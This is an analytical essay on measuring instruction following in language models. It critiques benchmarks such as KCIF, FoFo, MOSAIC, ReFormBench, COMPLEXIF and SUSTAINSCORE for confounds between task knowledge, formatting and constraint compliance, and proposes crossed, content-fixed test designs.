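They suggest that a large unclassified share probably points to severe failures to follow instructions. That is plausible for very small models such as Llama-3.2-1B, which has a billion parameters. Nearly 48% of its outputs were unclassified errors when the task was to manipulate text. But a correct answer with a missing full stop would also match nothing on the lists, and so would a long sentence reversed correctly except for two swapped letters. The unclassified fifth could therefore include both the worst failures and the most trivial ones.

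### The scores of 2024

Murthy and colleagues use the score for printing the right label as the baseline because it is close to what an ordinary exam measures. The table shows six models' baseline scores and their scores under each kind of instruction.

| Model | Label | Text | Letters | Add one | Format | Wrong options | All options | Average with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
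| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

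"Letters" covers reversing text and changing its case, and "Format" covers decimal places, numbers written as words and added strings. The last column is the label score minus the paper's average drop, which excludes the plain "Text" column.

On the ordinary exam, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B was slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. With instructions added, Llama lost 0.34 on average and GPT-4o lost 0.29, which put GPT-4o ahead by about 0.52 to 0.49. The gap may have been wider, because Llama's scores in the five columns from "Letters" to "All options" average only 0.42. (A separate score in the same paper fits 0.49.)

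Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B both scored 0.79 on labels, so an exam would not distinguish them, but Qwen scored ten points higher once the instructions were added. Its lead came from instructions involving numbers and lists. Llama was better at manipulating letters, so neither model was better at following every kind of instruction.

The 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models also had similar scores when they answered with a letter, at 0.75 and 0.79. Telling them to print the text of the answer instead lowered the larger model's score by 0.01 and the smaller model's by 0.20. Murthy and colleagues report that models often printed the letter anyway or reasoned without giving a final answer.

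More than 94% of all outputs contained the required word "Response:". The models were therefore good at following the one formatting instruction that appeared in every prompt, but they failed many of the others.

### Instructions that should change nothing

Some of KCIF's instructions apply only under a condition. One instruction tells the model to print the right answer, but to add 1 if the answer is a number. On a PIQA question about preparing windows for winter, the right answer is a phrase about weather stripping, so the model should print it unchanged. Murthy and colleagues call an instruction a distractor when, as here, it does not change the expected output.

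Distractors lowered scores by 5 to 20% compared with simply printing the text of the answer. The size of the drop varied with the instruction and the model:

| Models | Reversing and changing case | Other distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 55–75% | 5–10% |
| Qwen and Phi | 55–75% | 20–30% |
| GPT-4o and other frontier models | 35% | 10–15% |

The middle column is misleading. Its instruction was to reverse the answer and put it in alternating case, but most of the answers were numbers. Numbers have no case, though 12.5 can still be written backwards, and Murthy and colleagues concede in a footnote that the instruction partly applies to numbers with more than one digit. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from failures to reverse numbers correctly, which has little to do with distraction.

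The other distractors are better evidence. They require no arithmetic or spelling, and they are compared with a task that has the same expected output, so copying mistakes should affect both about equally. But a model still has to work out whether the condition holds, and the rules aren't obvious. If the right answer is "50 %", the model must add one to it when given the add-one instruction, which counts percentages as numbers. The instruction to write numbers in words doesn't count them, so there the model must leave "50 %" unchanged. A model that changes an answer it should have left alone has carried out an instruction that didn't apply, which is a very different failure from ignoring an instruction.

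### Is every lost mark a failure to follow instructions?

The drops in KCIF's scores are too large to read as rates of disobedience.

Part of the loss comes from skills such as reversing text, which models do poorly even without an exam question. GPT-4o averaged only 70.7% on the letter-level tasks in *CharBench* (2025), such as counting a letter or finding its position in a word. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) found that Gemma2-9B could spell out 97.4% of a set of common words but was much less reliable when it had to reason about individual letters. KCIF's "Letters" column averages reversal with changing text to upper case, which is far easier.

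Exact matching also marks answers wrong for tiny changes. PIQA's answers are often whole sentences with mistakes, and a model that corrected "your babies shoe" to "your baby's shoe" would lose the mark. Murthy and colleagues penalise such changes deliberately, because they don't expect a model with clear instructions to make them. This is fair for a test of copying, but a corrected apostrophe is weak evidence about whether the model understood the request.

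Some of the instructions are ambiguous. One tells the model to sort five percentages in alphabetical order and join their last digits. The options are 124, 120, 96, 90 and 64. Alphabetical order puts 120 before 64, because 1 comes before 6, and gives 04406. KCIF's expected output is 40604, which comes from sorting them by size. The prompt also says to sort the options "using their values", which could mean by size, but a model that took "alphabetical" literally would get zero. If the same program produced the rest of the answer key, this would affect every such question whose options have different numbers of digits.

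Alternating case has a similar problem. For a sentence that ends "with a knife.", the expected reversal begins ".EfInK A HtIw", which is correct only if spaces count in the alternation. Someone who alternated only the letters would write a lowercase "a" and fail the question.

Murthy and colleagues gave 75 items to two computer scientists to check that people could follow the instructions. The two got 98.67% and 94.67% right, which suggests most of the instructions are clear enough. They were presumably told the right answers first, because these scores are very high for a set that includes MMLU-Pro questions, so the scores shouldn't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 0.52.

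#### The baseline is a format too

Printing an answer's letter is itself an instruction, and some models fail to follow it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.55 when it had to print the letter and 0.66 when it had to print the answer's text. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so the letter score understated that knowledge by at least 11 points, and the drops measured from that score are too small.

Llama-3.2-1B is a more extreme case. Random guessing would get about a third of KCIF's mix of questions right, but Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.10 on labels, so most of its outputs can't have contained a usable label. Murthy and colleagues report that added instructions reduced its score by another 87.6%, but most of its baseline outputs were already format failures.

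The baseline also mixes easy and hard questions. KCIF subtracts each category's score from a single label score averaged over all five exams. But the add-one instruction applies only to numerical answers, which come from MathQA and MMLU-Pro, where a guess has a 10 or 20% chance of being right instead of 50%. The low scores in the "Add one" column may therefore partly reflect harder questions.

#### Models that don't know the answer

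If a model can't solve the salt problem, we can't tell whether it would have added one to the right answer. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Dividing the drop by the label score helps somewhat. By this measure, GPT-4o lost 36.2% of its label score and Llama-3.1-70B lost 52.5%. But this calculation assumes that a model gets the same questions right with and without the added instruction.

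A better method is to count only questions that the model has already answered correctly. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, do this for three instructions: choose a wrong option, give the opposite of a text's true sentiment, and print twice the answer to a mathematics problem. Their failure rate is

failure rate = P(prints the original answer when told to change it | answered correctly under the normal instruction).

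Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If it still gives the right answer on 20 of those 80 when told to choose a wrong one, its failure rate is 25%, because the 20 questions it originally got wrong don't count.

### What about newer models?

KCIF provides little evidence about newer models. The version that Murthy and colleagues published at the LREC conference in May 2026 has the same abstract as the earlier paper, including the range of model sizes and the drops of 40 to 50% for large models. The leaderboard in the benchmark's public code, IBM's *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks*, lists only models from 2024.

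More recently, Farajidizaji and Raina tested five models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family with reasoning switched off. The table gives accuracy on school reading questions, then the failure rate on those questions, on film reviews and on arithmetic problems. Each figure is an average over three wordings of the instruction.

| Parameters | Reading accuracy | Failure: choose a wrong option | Failure: give the opposite sentiment | Failure: double the answer |
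|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The 4-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models are only two points apart on reading accuracy, but their failure rates on the same questions are 80.7% and 25.1%. This is the same pattern as in KCIF's pairs, and lack of knowledge can't explain it, because the failure rate leaves out the questions each model got wrong. Badly formatted answers can't explain it either, because for the reading questions the program compares the probabilities of the four letters, which makes every response a valid option.

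The smaller failure rates need to be read with some care. A model that picked letters at random would choose the right option 25% of the time, so 25.1% is no better than ignoring the question. For doubling, only repeating the original number counts as a failure, so a model that prints a number that is neither the original nor its double is not counted as failing. The 2-billion model's 21.5% is also based on only about 11 problems, since it solved just 5.9% of the 180 under the normal instruction.

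Wording mattered a great deal for the middle-sized models. When told to give the opposite of the true sentiment of sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model still gave the true sentiment 57.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings. It must have nearly always followed at least one wording and mostly failed to follow at least one other, so a study that used a single wording could have reported very different results depending on which one it chose.

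The largest Qwen3.5 model did well on most of these tasks, but results from other families make it doubtful that large models do so in general. On the deliberately wrong answers in Inverse IFEval, Zhang and colleagues report 93.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 75.3% for GPT-5 and 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is many times larger than any of the Qwen3.5 models in the table. The questions and marking were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Qwen3.5 results, but a score of zero from a model that large suggests that training matters at least as much as size.

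## How can constraints be varied while the content stays fixed?

In a content-fixed test, a model gets the same question several times, each time with a different instruction about the form of the answer. If the model follows one instruction more often than another, the question can't explain the difference. KCIF comes close, but it gives each response a single strict mark, and several of its instructions, such as adding one to a number, change what the right output is.

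### Crossing questions with constraints

A crossed design pairs every question with every constraint. For example, the constellation question from MMLU would appear once with an instruction to answer in capitals, once with a ban on commas and once with a ten-word limit. For each pairing, researchers record whether the answer is right, reading it leniently, and separately record whether the response satisfies the constraint.

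Here is an invented example. A test has an easy task and a difficult one, each with a simple constraint and a hard one, and a model complies this often:

| | Simple constraint | Hard constraint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy task** | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |
| **Difficult task** | 93% | 60% | 76.5% |
| **Average** | 94% | 75% | |

The effect of the constraint is 94 − 75 = 19 points, the average drop in compliance when the hard constraint replaces the simple one. The effect of the task is 92.5 − 76.5 = 16 points, the average drop in compliance with the same two instructions when the difficult task replaces the easy one. The hard constraint lowers compliance by 5 points on the easy task and 33 on the difficult one. The difference between those drops, 28 points, is the interaction.

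A large interaction makes the averages misleading. In the example, the hard constraint lowers compliance by 19 points on average, but by 5 points on the easy task and 33 on the difficult one. Without an interaction, it would lower compliance by 5 points on both tasks, and the bottom right cell would be 88% instead of 60%. Someone who had tested the hard constraint only on easy tasks would expect about 88%. The interaction also appears in the odds of compliance, which the hard constraint divides by 2.1 on the easy task and 8.9 on the difficult one, so it isn't just a result of percentages being compressed near 100%.

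A second table, with the share of correct answers in each cell, would show whether the constraints reduce the model's accuracy. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that they can.

Some recent tests record both correctness and compliance without varying the constraints on a fixed task. *CIFE* (2025), a test of code writing, reports how many responses satisfy every constraint and how many of those also work. These figures don't give the total share of working programs, because they leave out programs that work but break a constraint. *SciMIF* (2026), which combines scientific questions with images, reports all four combinations of right or wrong and compliant or noncompliant. Fewer than 30% of each model's responses were both right and compliant, and about 20% were right but broke a constraint.

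Even when constraints are judged separately from the answer, a scientific mistake can count as a broken constraint. *SciIF* (2026) has a language model judge each constraint this way on university-level science problems, but if a response claims to have checked its own work, the judge must confirm that the check is correct.

A crossed design also needs tasks that differ in difficulty. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) attaches constraints to 420 mathematics problems that range from primary school exercises to competition questions. Testing every problem under each of ten constraints would take 4,200 responses per model, which is well within the size of current benchmarks.

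### Two attempts from 2024

*FoFo* (Xia, Xing and colleagues, 2024) splits instruction following into following content and following format. Its 494 long prompts cover 248 text formats from fields such as healthcare, law and finance. One prompt asks for a prescription for a 55-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, with the medicines in a table and the lifestyle advice in bullet points. GPT-4 judged only the format, and one missed requirement failed the whole response. For content, *FoFo* used the models' scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two existing benchmarks in which a model judges answers to open questions.

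OpenChat V3.2-super and WizardLM 13B V1.2, two small open models, had nearly the same content scores on AlpacaEval (89.5% and 89.2%) but scored 31.2% and 63.5% on format. From contrasts like this, the team concluded that following formats is independent of other abilities. Their table doesn't support that, because among the eleven models with both a format score and an MT-Bench score, those that were better at one were usually better at the other, with some large exceptions. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.79.

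The content and format scores also came from different prompts, so the content wasn't fixed. The format score partly measured content, since a prescription with no lifestyle advice would fail on format. GPT-4 was also a lenient judge. Human experts disagreed with it on 16 of 100 judgements of Mistral 7B's responses, and in all 16 GPT-4 had passed a response that broke a requirement. Xia and colleagues estimate that Mistral's true score was 39.4% instead of 46.9%, but that would be right only if all 100 judgements had been passes. If 16 in every 100 responses were wrongly passed, the true score was about 31%.

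In the same year, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, did keep the questions fixed. They tested four models with 15 output formats on eight tasks. This is how GPT-3.5 did on the same set of MMLU questions, without written reasoning, when it had to mark its final answer in seven different ways:

| How to mark the answer | Compliance | Strict score | Corrected score |
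|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 98.8% | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| Filling in "So the answer is:" | 96.4% | 63.9% | 66.2% |
| Opening and closing tags | 88.8% | 48.5% | 54.6% |
| Italics | 85.4% | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Double square brackets | 52.9% | 31.7% | 59.8% |
| Double parentheses | 49.4% | 28.5% | 57.8% |
| Triple quotation marks | 39.1% | 26.7% | 68.3% |

The questions demand the same knowledge in every row, yet the strict score ranges from 26.7% to 66.6%. The last column is the study's attempt to remove the effect of non-compliance:

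corrected score = strict score ÷ compliance rate.

Measuring accuracy only among compliant answers moves triple quotation marks from last place to first, because GPT-3.5 was usually right the few times it used them.

The correction works if the compliant answers are a representative sample of all the answers, and the paper's proof assumes they are. But a model may comply more often on questions it finds easy, or on questions where it has nothing to explain. Imaginary Model A has a true accuracy of 90% and complies 70% of the time, so its strict score could be anywhere from 60% to 70%. Dividing that score by 70% gives an estimate between 86% and 100%.

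The correction breaks down when compliance is very low. Mistral-7B used the triple quotation marks on 0.03% of the MMLU questions, and its corrected score was 100%. When it reasoned step by step first, it used them on 0.12%, and its corrected score was 8.3%. Do and colleagues flag estimates like these as unreliable, but their reliability test covers only random error, so it can't detect a compliant sample that is unusually easy. They also include the flagged estimates in their averages, which for Mistral are 58.7% when it answers with a letter and 4.2% when it answers with the text of the option. In the four conditions behind the 4.2%, Mistral complied between 0% and 2.2% of the time, and they counted the condition with no compliant answers as zero accuracy. So the comparison is mostly between a format that Mistral could follow and one that it couldn't.

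A similar problem affects the paper's best-known result, that training GPT-3.5 on 6,500 formatted examples cut the variance of its scores across the seven formats from 235.33 to 0.71. The starting figure is the variance of the strict scores in the table above. The corrected scores have a variance of about 61, so the paper's own correction removes roughly three-quarters of the original variance. Training raised compliance to 99.6%, which would remove that portion regardless of any effect on the model's answers.

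Some of the spread in the table must have another cause. Even if every non-compliant answer in the italics row were correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy there would be 52.8%, below its 66.6% with bold. Unless the extraction program misread the italics, the instruction to use them changed which answers the model gave.

### A list of constraints for any task

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a test that treats constraints as a separate list that researchers can attach to any task. MOSAIC has four writing tasks (a marketing email, a product review, an FAQ entry and an internal memo) and eight products, such as a smartphone and a savings account. Each prompt adds between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21. The researchers generated 765,472 prompts and sampled 4,000 of them so that each constraint appears about equally often with every task,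 with every product and in every position in the list.

Programs check the constraints on formatting, vocabulary and sentences, and GPT-4o mini judges the rest. Each check produces a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or higher counts as compliance. The table gives results for four of the constraints.

| Model | Reply in JSON | Positive language | Two or three paragraphs | Lists with dashes |
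|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 76% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99% | 100% | 57% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 85% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 99% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 97% | 100% | 95% | 7% |

Because the sample is balanced, harder tasks can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on JSON but 7% on dashes. The other constraints in a prompt may well matter, though. The dash constraint asks for a body made of lists, while another asks for a body of two or three paragraphs, and it is hard to satisfy both. Given how the number of constraints varies, about six in ten prompts with either instruction should also contain the other. The three models with the best scores on paragraphs have the worst scores on dashes, which suggests that they gave priority to the paragraphs.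 If so, DeepSeek-R1's 7% partly reflects which of two conflicting instructions it chose to follow.

Purpura and colleagues look for such conflicts by calculating how compliance with one constraint correlates with compliance with another. For nearly all the models, responses that used the required keywords tended to miss the readability target, probably because the keywords contain long words. Position in the list also mattered, with the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models following early constraints more reliably and Mixtral, Claude and Gemini doing better on later ones.

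The paper overstates its case when it describes the design as a pure assessment of instruction following, independent of how good a model is at the task. Some of the 21 constraints are about content, including reporting product features accurately and supporting every claim with a reason. The four tasks are all fairly easy pieces of business writing, so the test can't show how compliance changes when tasks get harder. Apart from the content constraints, it also doesn't measure the quality of the email or memo.

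The column for positive language has a different problem. A marketing email for wireless earbuds will be positive whether or not anyone asks for that. A score of 100% could mean that the models followed the instruction perfectly or that it had no effect on them.

### Asking a model to depart from its habits

To tell whether a model is following an instruction or writing as it usually does, testers need to know what it would have written without the instruction. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 910 questions without formatting instructions. They recorded which of 66 formatting features each response contained, such as a bullet list, section headings or a closing offer of more help. Each feature can be turned into two constraints, one requiring it and one forbidding it.

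The benchmark has 5,000 instructions, each of which adds three such constraints to one of the questions. All the models get the same instructions, but their defaults differ. A ban on bullet points opposes a model's default if its original answer had bullet points and agrees with it otherwise. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, 7,959 of the 15,000 constraints (53%) opposed the default.

Gao and colleagues report two scores. The Three-Constraint Pass Rate (TCPR) is the share of responses that satisfy all three constraints. The Equal-Weight Multi-Constraint Correction Rate (EMCR) counts only constraints that oppose the model's default, and requires the model to satisfy them every time they appear with the same question.

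Their worked example has a model whose original answer contained a bullet list and a closing invitation but no headings. Three instructions then ask for changes:

| Instruction | No bullet list | Add headings | No closing invitation | Constraints that agree with the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | None |
| 2 | Pass | Fail | Not asked | One pass |
| 3 | Pass | Not asked | Not asked | Two passes |

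Two of the three responses satisfy everything, so the TCPR is 66.7%. The EMCR averages three rates:

- **Single constraints.** Only constraints that appear at least twice count. The model always avoided the bullet list but missed the headings once, which gives 1/2.
- **Pairs.** Both members of a pair must pass wherever either appears. Of the three pairs, only the one without headings does, which gives 1/3.
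- **All three together.** The missed headings make this set fail, which gives 0.

The average of 1/2, 1/3 and 0 is 27.8%.

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came first on both measures, with a TCPR of 82.8% and an EMCR of 64.7%. The lowest EMCR among the ten models was 34.0%. These figures make the models look less reliable than they are. In Kimi K3's results, a single constraint appears in about four instructions on average, and the model satisfied it in all of them 80.2% of the time. A model that satisfied such a constraint about 95% of the time, with random failures, would get the same result. Gao and colleagues also discarded the easiest instructions, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary formatting requests.

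A smaller experiment is more informative about habits. In it, Qwen3.6-27B answered each question with the three constraints one at a time and then with all three together.

| | One at a time | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints that oppose the default | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| Constraints that agree with the default | 91.3% | 87.3% |

When the model had only one constraint to follow, its score was just 4.5 points lower if that constraint went against its default. This drop is smaller than some models' very low scores on Inverse IFEval might suggest, although the two tests use different instructions. The model still failed almost 9% of the time when constraints agreed with its default, because the benchmark compares constraints with defaults in general terms. For example, a model may already use headings, but the instruction may demand exactly three headings with particular names.

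This experiment also measures how much combining constraints reduces compliance. If the three constraints didn't affect each other, we would expect the model to satisfy all three 70.5% of the time, based on its separate results. It did so 64.4% of the time.

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret, because each model's EMCR covers a different set of constraints. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest TCPR of the ten models (51.8%), but its EMCR (40.1%) was higher than that of the much larger Qwen3-235B (34.0%). That could mean that the small model is better at changing its habits or that its habits were easier to change. The scores also do not depend on the content of the answers, so a response with the right headings and no bullet list would pass even if everything under the headings was false.

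### Keeping only tasks that a model has solved

Some pairings of question and constraint are impossible. A model can't answer with one of four options and nothing else while also meeting a minimum word count, so failing that pairing doesn't show a weakness in the model. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by keeping only tasks that a strong model has solved.

They start with requests from existing datasets and have a language model remove every requirement about the output, leaving only the task. They then draw one to three of the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues introduced and place them at different points in a conversation with four to ten user messages. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to eight final responses, and the task stays in the test if at least one response satisfies every constraint. The part of the benchmark with mechanical constraints has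 1,245 tasks. A program marks only the last response, which has to satisfy every constraint stated earlier.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks. On average, models passed 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference. The number of constraints and the number of messages vary independently, so Xu and colleagues could check the effect of each separately.

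The program fails responses for small slips. In one task, the model must write a poem in which the last word of each sentence is the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and started the next with "Sea-light". As in IFEval, the program doesn't check the quality of the response, so a poor poem can pass.

The results show some sign of the task effect that a crossed design would measure. If each constraint failed independently, the chance of satisfying all of them would be the product of the separate chances. Every model did better than that, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three. Failures therefore cluster in certain tasks, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some tasks make every constraint harder to follow. To confirm this, they would have to put the same constraints on other tasks and see whether compliance changed.

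The filter may also hide part of the interaction that a crossed design is meant to find. If a strong model satisfies a difficult combination of task and constraint only 10% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and the filter will drop the task. The filter therefore removes some possible tasks along with the impossible ones, especially where a difficult task is paired with a hard constraint, which is where an interaction would be largest.

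The filter could also affect the results on the number of constraints. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) argues that this number is a poor measure of load, because each added constraint also makes the task harder. For example, fitting ten required words into a coherent text takes more skill than fitting in two. Yet in this benchmark, models satisfied individual constraints about as often when a task had three as when it had one. The filter might explain that, because a task with three constraints survives only if a strong model can satisfy all three, which favours easier constraints. The experiment with Qwen3.6-27B avoids this problem by using the same constraints separately and together, and it did find a small loss.

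### What a content-fixed test needs

The constraints must not alter the answer. The original answer key still applies if the model is told to write in capitals or to end with a set phrase. An instruction to support every claim with evidence changes the content, and a short word limit may leave no room for the steps of the working. Constraints also have to suit every question in the test, so digits can't be banned if some of the answers are numbers.

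Every question should also appear with no constraint at all. This gives a baseline for correctness, and it shows how often the model satisfies each constraint by accident. Suppose, as another invented example, that 80% of a model's ordinary answers contain no bullet points, and that this rises to 95% when the prompt forbids them. The compliance score is 95%, but the instruction had only 20 answers in every 100 to change, and it changed 15 of them, or 75%. In general, if *f*₀ is compliance without the instruction and *f*₁ is compliance with it, then

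share of answers corrected = (*f*₁ − *f*₀) ÷ (1 − *f*₀).

The formula assumes that the instruction never makes the model violate a constraint it would have satisfied by default. By this measure, the model is better at following the constraint that it never satisfies by default but satisfies 80% of the time on request, even though the other constraint has a higher compliance score.

When *f*₀ is close to 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result is mostly noise. The constraints should therefore be ones the model doesn't already satisfy by default. Defaults differ between models, but choosing different constraints for each model makes the models hard to compare. One solution is to ask every question twice, once with each of two opposite constraints, such as "use bullet points" and "do not use bullet points". One of the two will oppose the model's default, whatever it is,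 and every model still gets the same test.

Repeated samples are necessary because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline is a single response. If a model uses bullet points in half of its answers to a question, chance determines how its habit is classified from one response. Constrained responses also need repeated samples, because one response per cell can't distinguish a question on which the model complies 60% of the time from one on which it always complies.

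Repeating a prompt is not a substitute for using many questions, especially when measuring an interaction, because the estimate combines the errors of four cells. In the invented example at the start, the margin of error on the 28-point interaction would be about 13 points either way with 100 independent responses per cell, and about 4 points with 1,000.

The wording of each constraint needs to vary too. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) rephrases only the constraint and keeps the task, the required count and the checking program the same. A model can satisfy one version and fail another. The layout of the prompt may also matter. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tests this by presenting the same content as plain text, prose, Markdown and a table while increasing the number of instructions. A test that uses one wording and one layout can't show whether a model has trouble with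 the constraint itself or only with that presentation of it.

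## Do constraints make models worse at the task itself?

Content-fixed tests rely on the assumption that a question stays equally hard whatever the instruction. That assumption fails if, for example, a ban on commas makes a model miss a question it would otherwise get right. This loss of correct answers from adding a constraint is called interference.

Lenient scoring can't correct for interference, because the answer itself is wrong. A model may know the answer and follow the instruction but still answer incorrectly, and it then gets the same score as if it hadn't known the answer. Interference may partly explain why GPT-3.5 scored so much lower on MMLU with italics than with bold. If interference were worse on hard questions, it would appear in a crossed design as an interaction between the instruction and question difficulty.

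### Repeating a success under constraints

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* measures the effect with a score called SUSTAINSCORE. The researchers give a model a set of tasks and keep only the ones it solves. They turn features of each successful answer into constraints. If an answer had 20 sentences and never used the word "metal", the new prompt might require at least 18 sentences and ban "metal". Each prompt gets five constraints covering length, keywords, method, style and structure. SUSTAINSCORE is the share of these tasks that the model still solves with the constraints added.

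The constraints shouldn't make the task impossible, because the model has already written an answer that meets them. The researchers checked 200 constraints by hand, and 195 matched the original answer.

The study tested 21 models on mathematics, code and questions that require combining several facts. The table lists six of the models, with their IFEval scores for comparison.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Combining facts | Code | Overall |
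|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.4% | 92.2% | 62.4% | 92.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.4% | 92.8% | 76.4% | 55.9% | 75.0% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best overall score of the 21 models. GPT-4.1-mini does nearly as well on IFEval, but when constraints were added, it solved only about half of the coding tasks it had solved without them.

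Some of the failures are plain mistakes in reasoning. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved this without constraints. When it was told to write at least 18 sentences under clear headings and avoid the word "metal", it correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. It had left out Monic's crabs, and it didn't catch the error in a paragraph it wrote to check its work.

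### Why the baseline isn't 100%

It is tempting to read a SUSTAINSCORE of 91.4% as an 8.6% loss due to constraints. But the test keeps only a model's successes, and some successes are lucky. Suppose a model always solves half of the questions in a test and has an even chance on each of the others. Out of 100 questions, it solves 75 on average, of which 25 were lucky. If it tries those 75 again, it will solve about 62.5 of them, or 83%, with no constraints in the prompt. In general, if *p* is the chance of solving a given question, the expected score on the second try is

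average of *p*² ÷ average of *p*,

which is below 100% unless the model's chance on every question is either 0 or 1.

The study ran its models at temperature 0, so they chose the most probable token each time. Repeating the same prompt would therefore produce nearly the same answer. But any rewording, even one that adds no constraint, can change the answer to a borderline question.

The study shows this with a control in which a language model rewrote the mathematics questions to be as long as the constrained prompts, without adding any requirements.

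| Model | Longer wording, no constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% |

Longer wording without constraints lowers scores by an average of 5.4 points, though the paper calls this drop negligible. With constraints, the average drop is 10.6 points, so about half of the apparent interference occurs without any constraints. Some of the 5.4 points may come from rewrites that accidentally changed a question, but the longer wording is still a much fairer baseline than 100%. Against that baseline, the constraints lower these models' scores by about 5 points.

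Another result also suggests that the constraints themselves don't cause most of the loss. If they did, adding five should lower scores much more than adding one. Among the 15 smaller models in the study, adding one constraint to the mathematics tasks lowered scores by 9.6 to 12.5 points, depending on the type of constraint, and adding all five lowered them by about 13.

The control covers only mathematics, where the losses were smallest. On the questions that combine several facts, the models initially solved only 13 to 45% of the tasks. A larger share of those successes was probably lucky, so selection may explain more of the loss there.

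### Format failures return in the task score

The researchers inspected 50 failures by hand and found two main types. In a reasoning error, the model gets the substance wrong. In an "output specification error", it finds the right core solution but leaves out something the task required, such as a unit, or gives the answer in a form that the marking program rejects. SUSTAINSCORE counts both as failures at the task, so it partly brings back the confound in exam scores.

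One coding task required a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", and a constraint required function or variable names to include "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct code but named the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting", so it failed. It could have satisfied both instructions by putting "close" in a variable name. The model failed to reconcile two instructions about names, which is not evidence that the constraint made it worse at programming.

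GPT-4.1-mini's 50.8% on code could include many failures like this. For the smaller models, a single keyword constraint lowered the code score to 70.0%, while a constraint on structure left it at 87.4%. That is the pattern one would expect if wrong names caused a lot of the failures, though the study doesn't break down its code errors by type. (The original code scores are also odd. Five of the leading models solved exactly 77.1% of the tasks, which suggests that faulty test cases or some other shared limit held them back.)

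A model can also keep a high SUSTAINSCORE by ignoring the constraints, since only success at the task counts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is worse at following instructions on IFEval than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is from the same family, but it scores 92.1% on constrained code, against 55.9% for the other model. The same problem affects the paper's suggestion that reinforcement learning makes models more robust. In all four families the paper compares, the model trained with reinforcement learning had the highest SUSTAINSCORE on mathematics but a lower IFEval score than the ordinary instruction-tuned model. In one family, it scored 52.8% on IFEval, against 87.4% for the instruction-tuned model.

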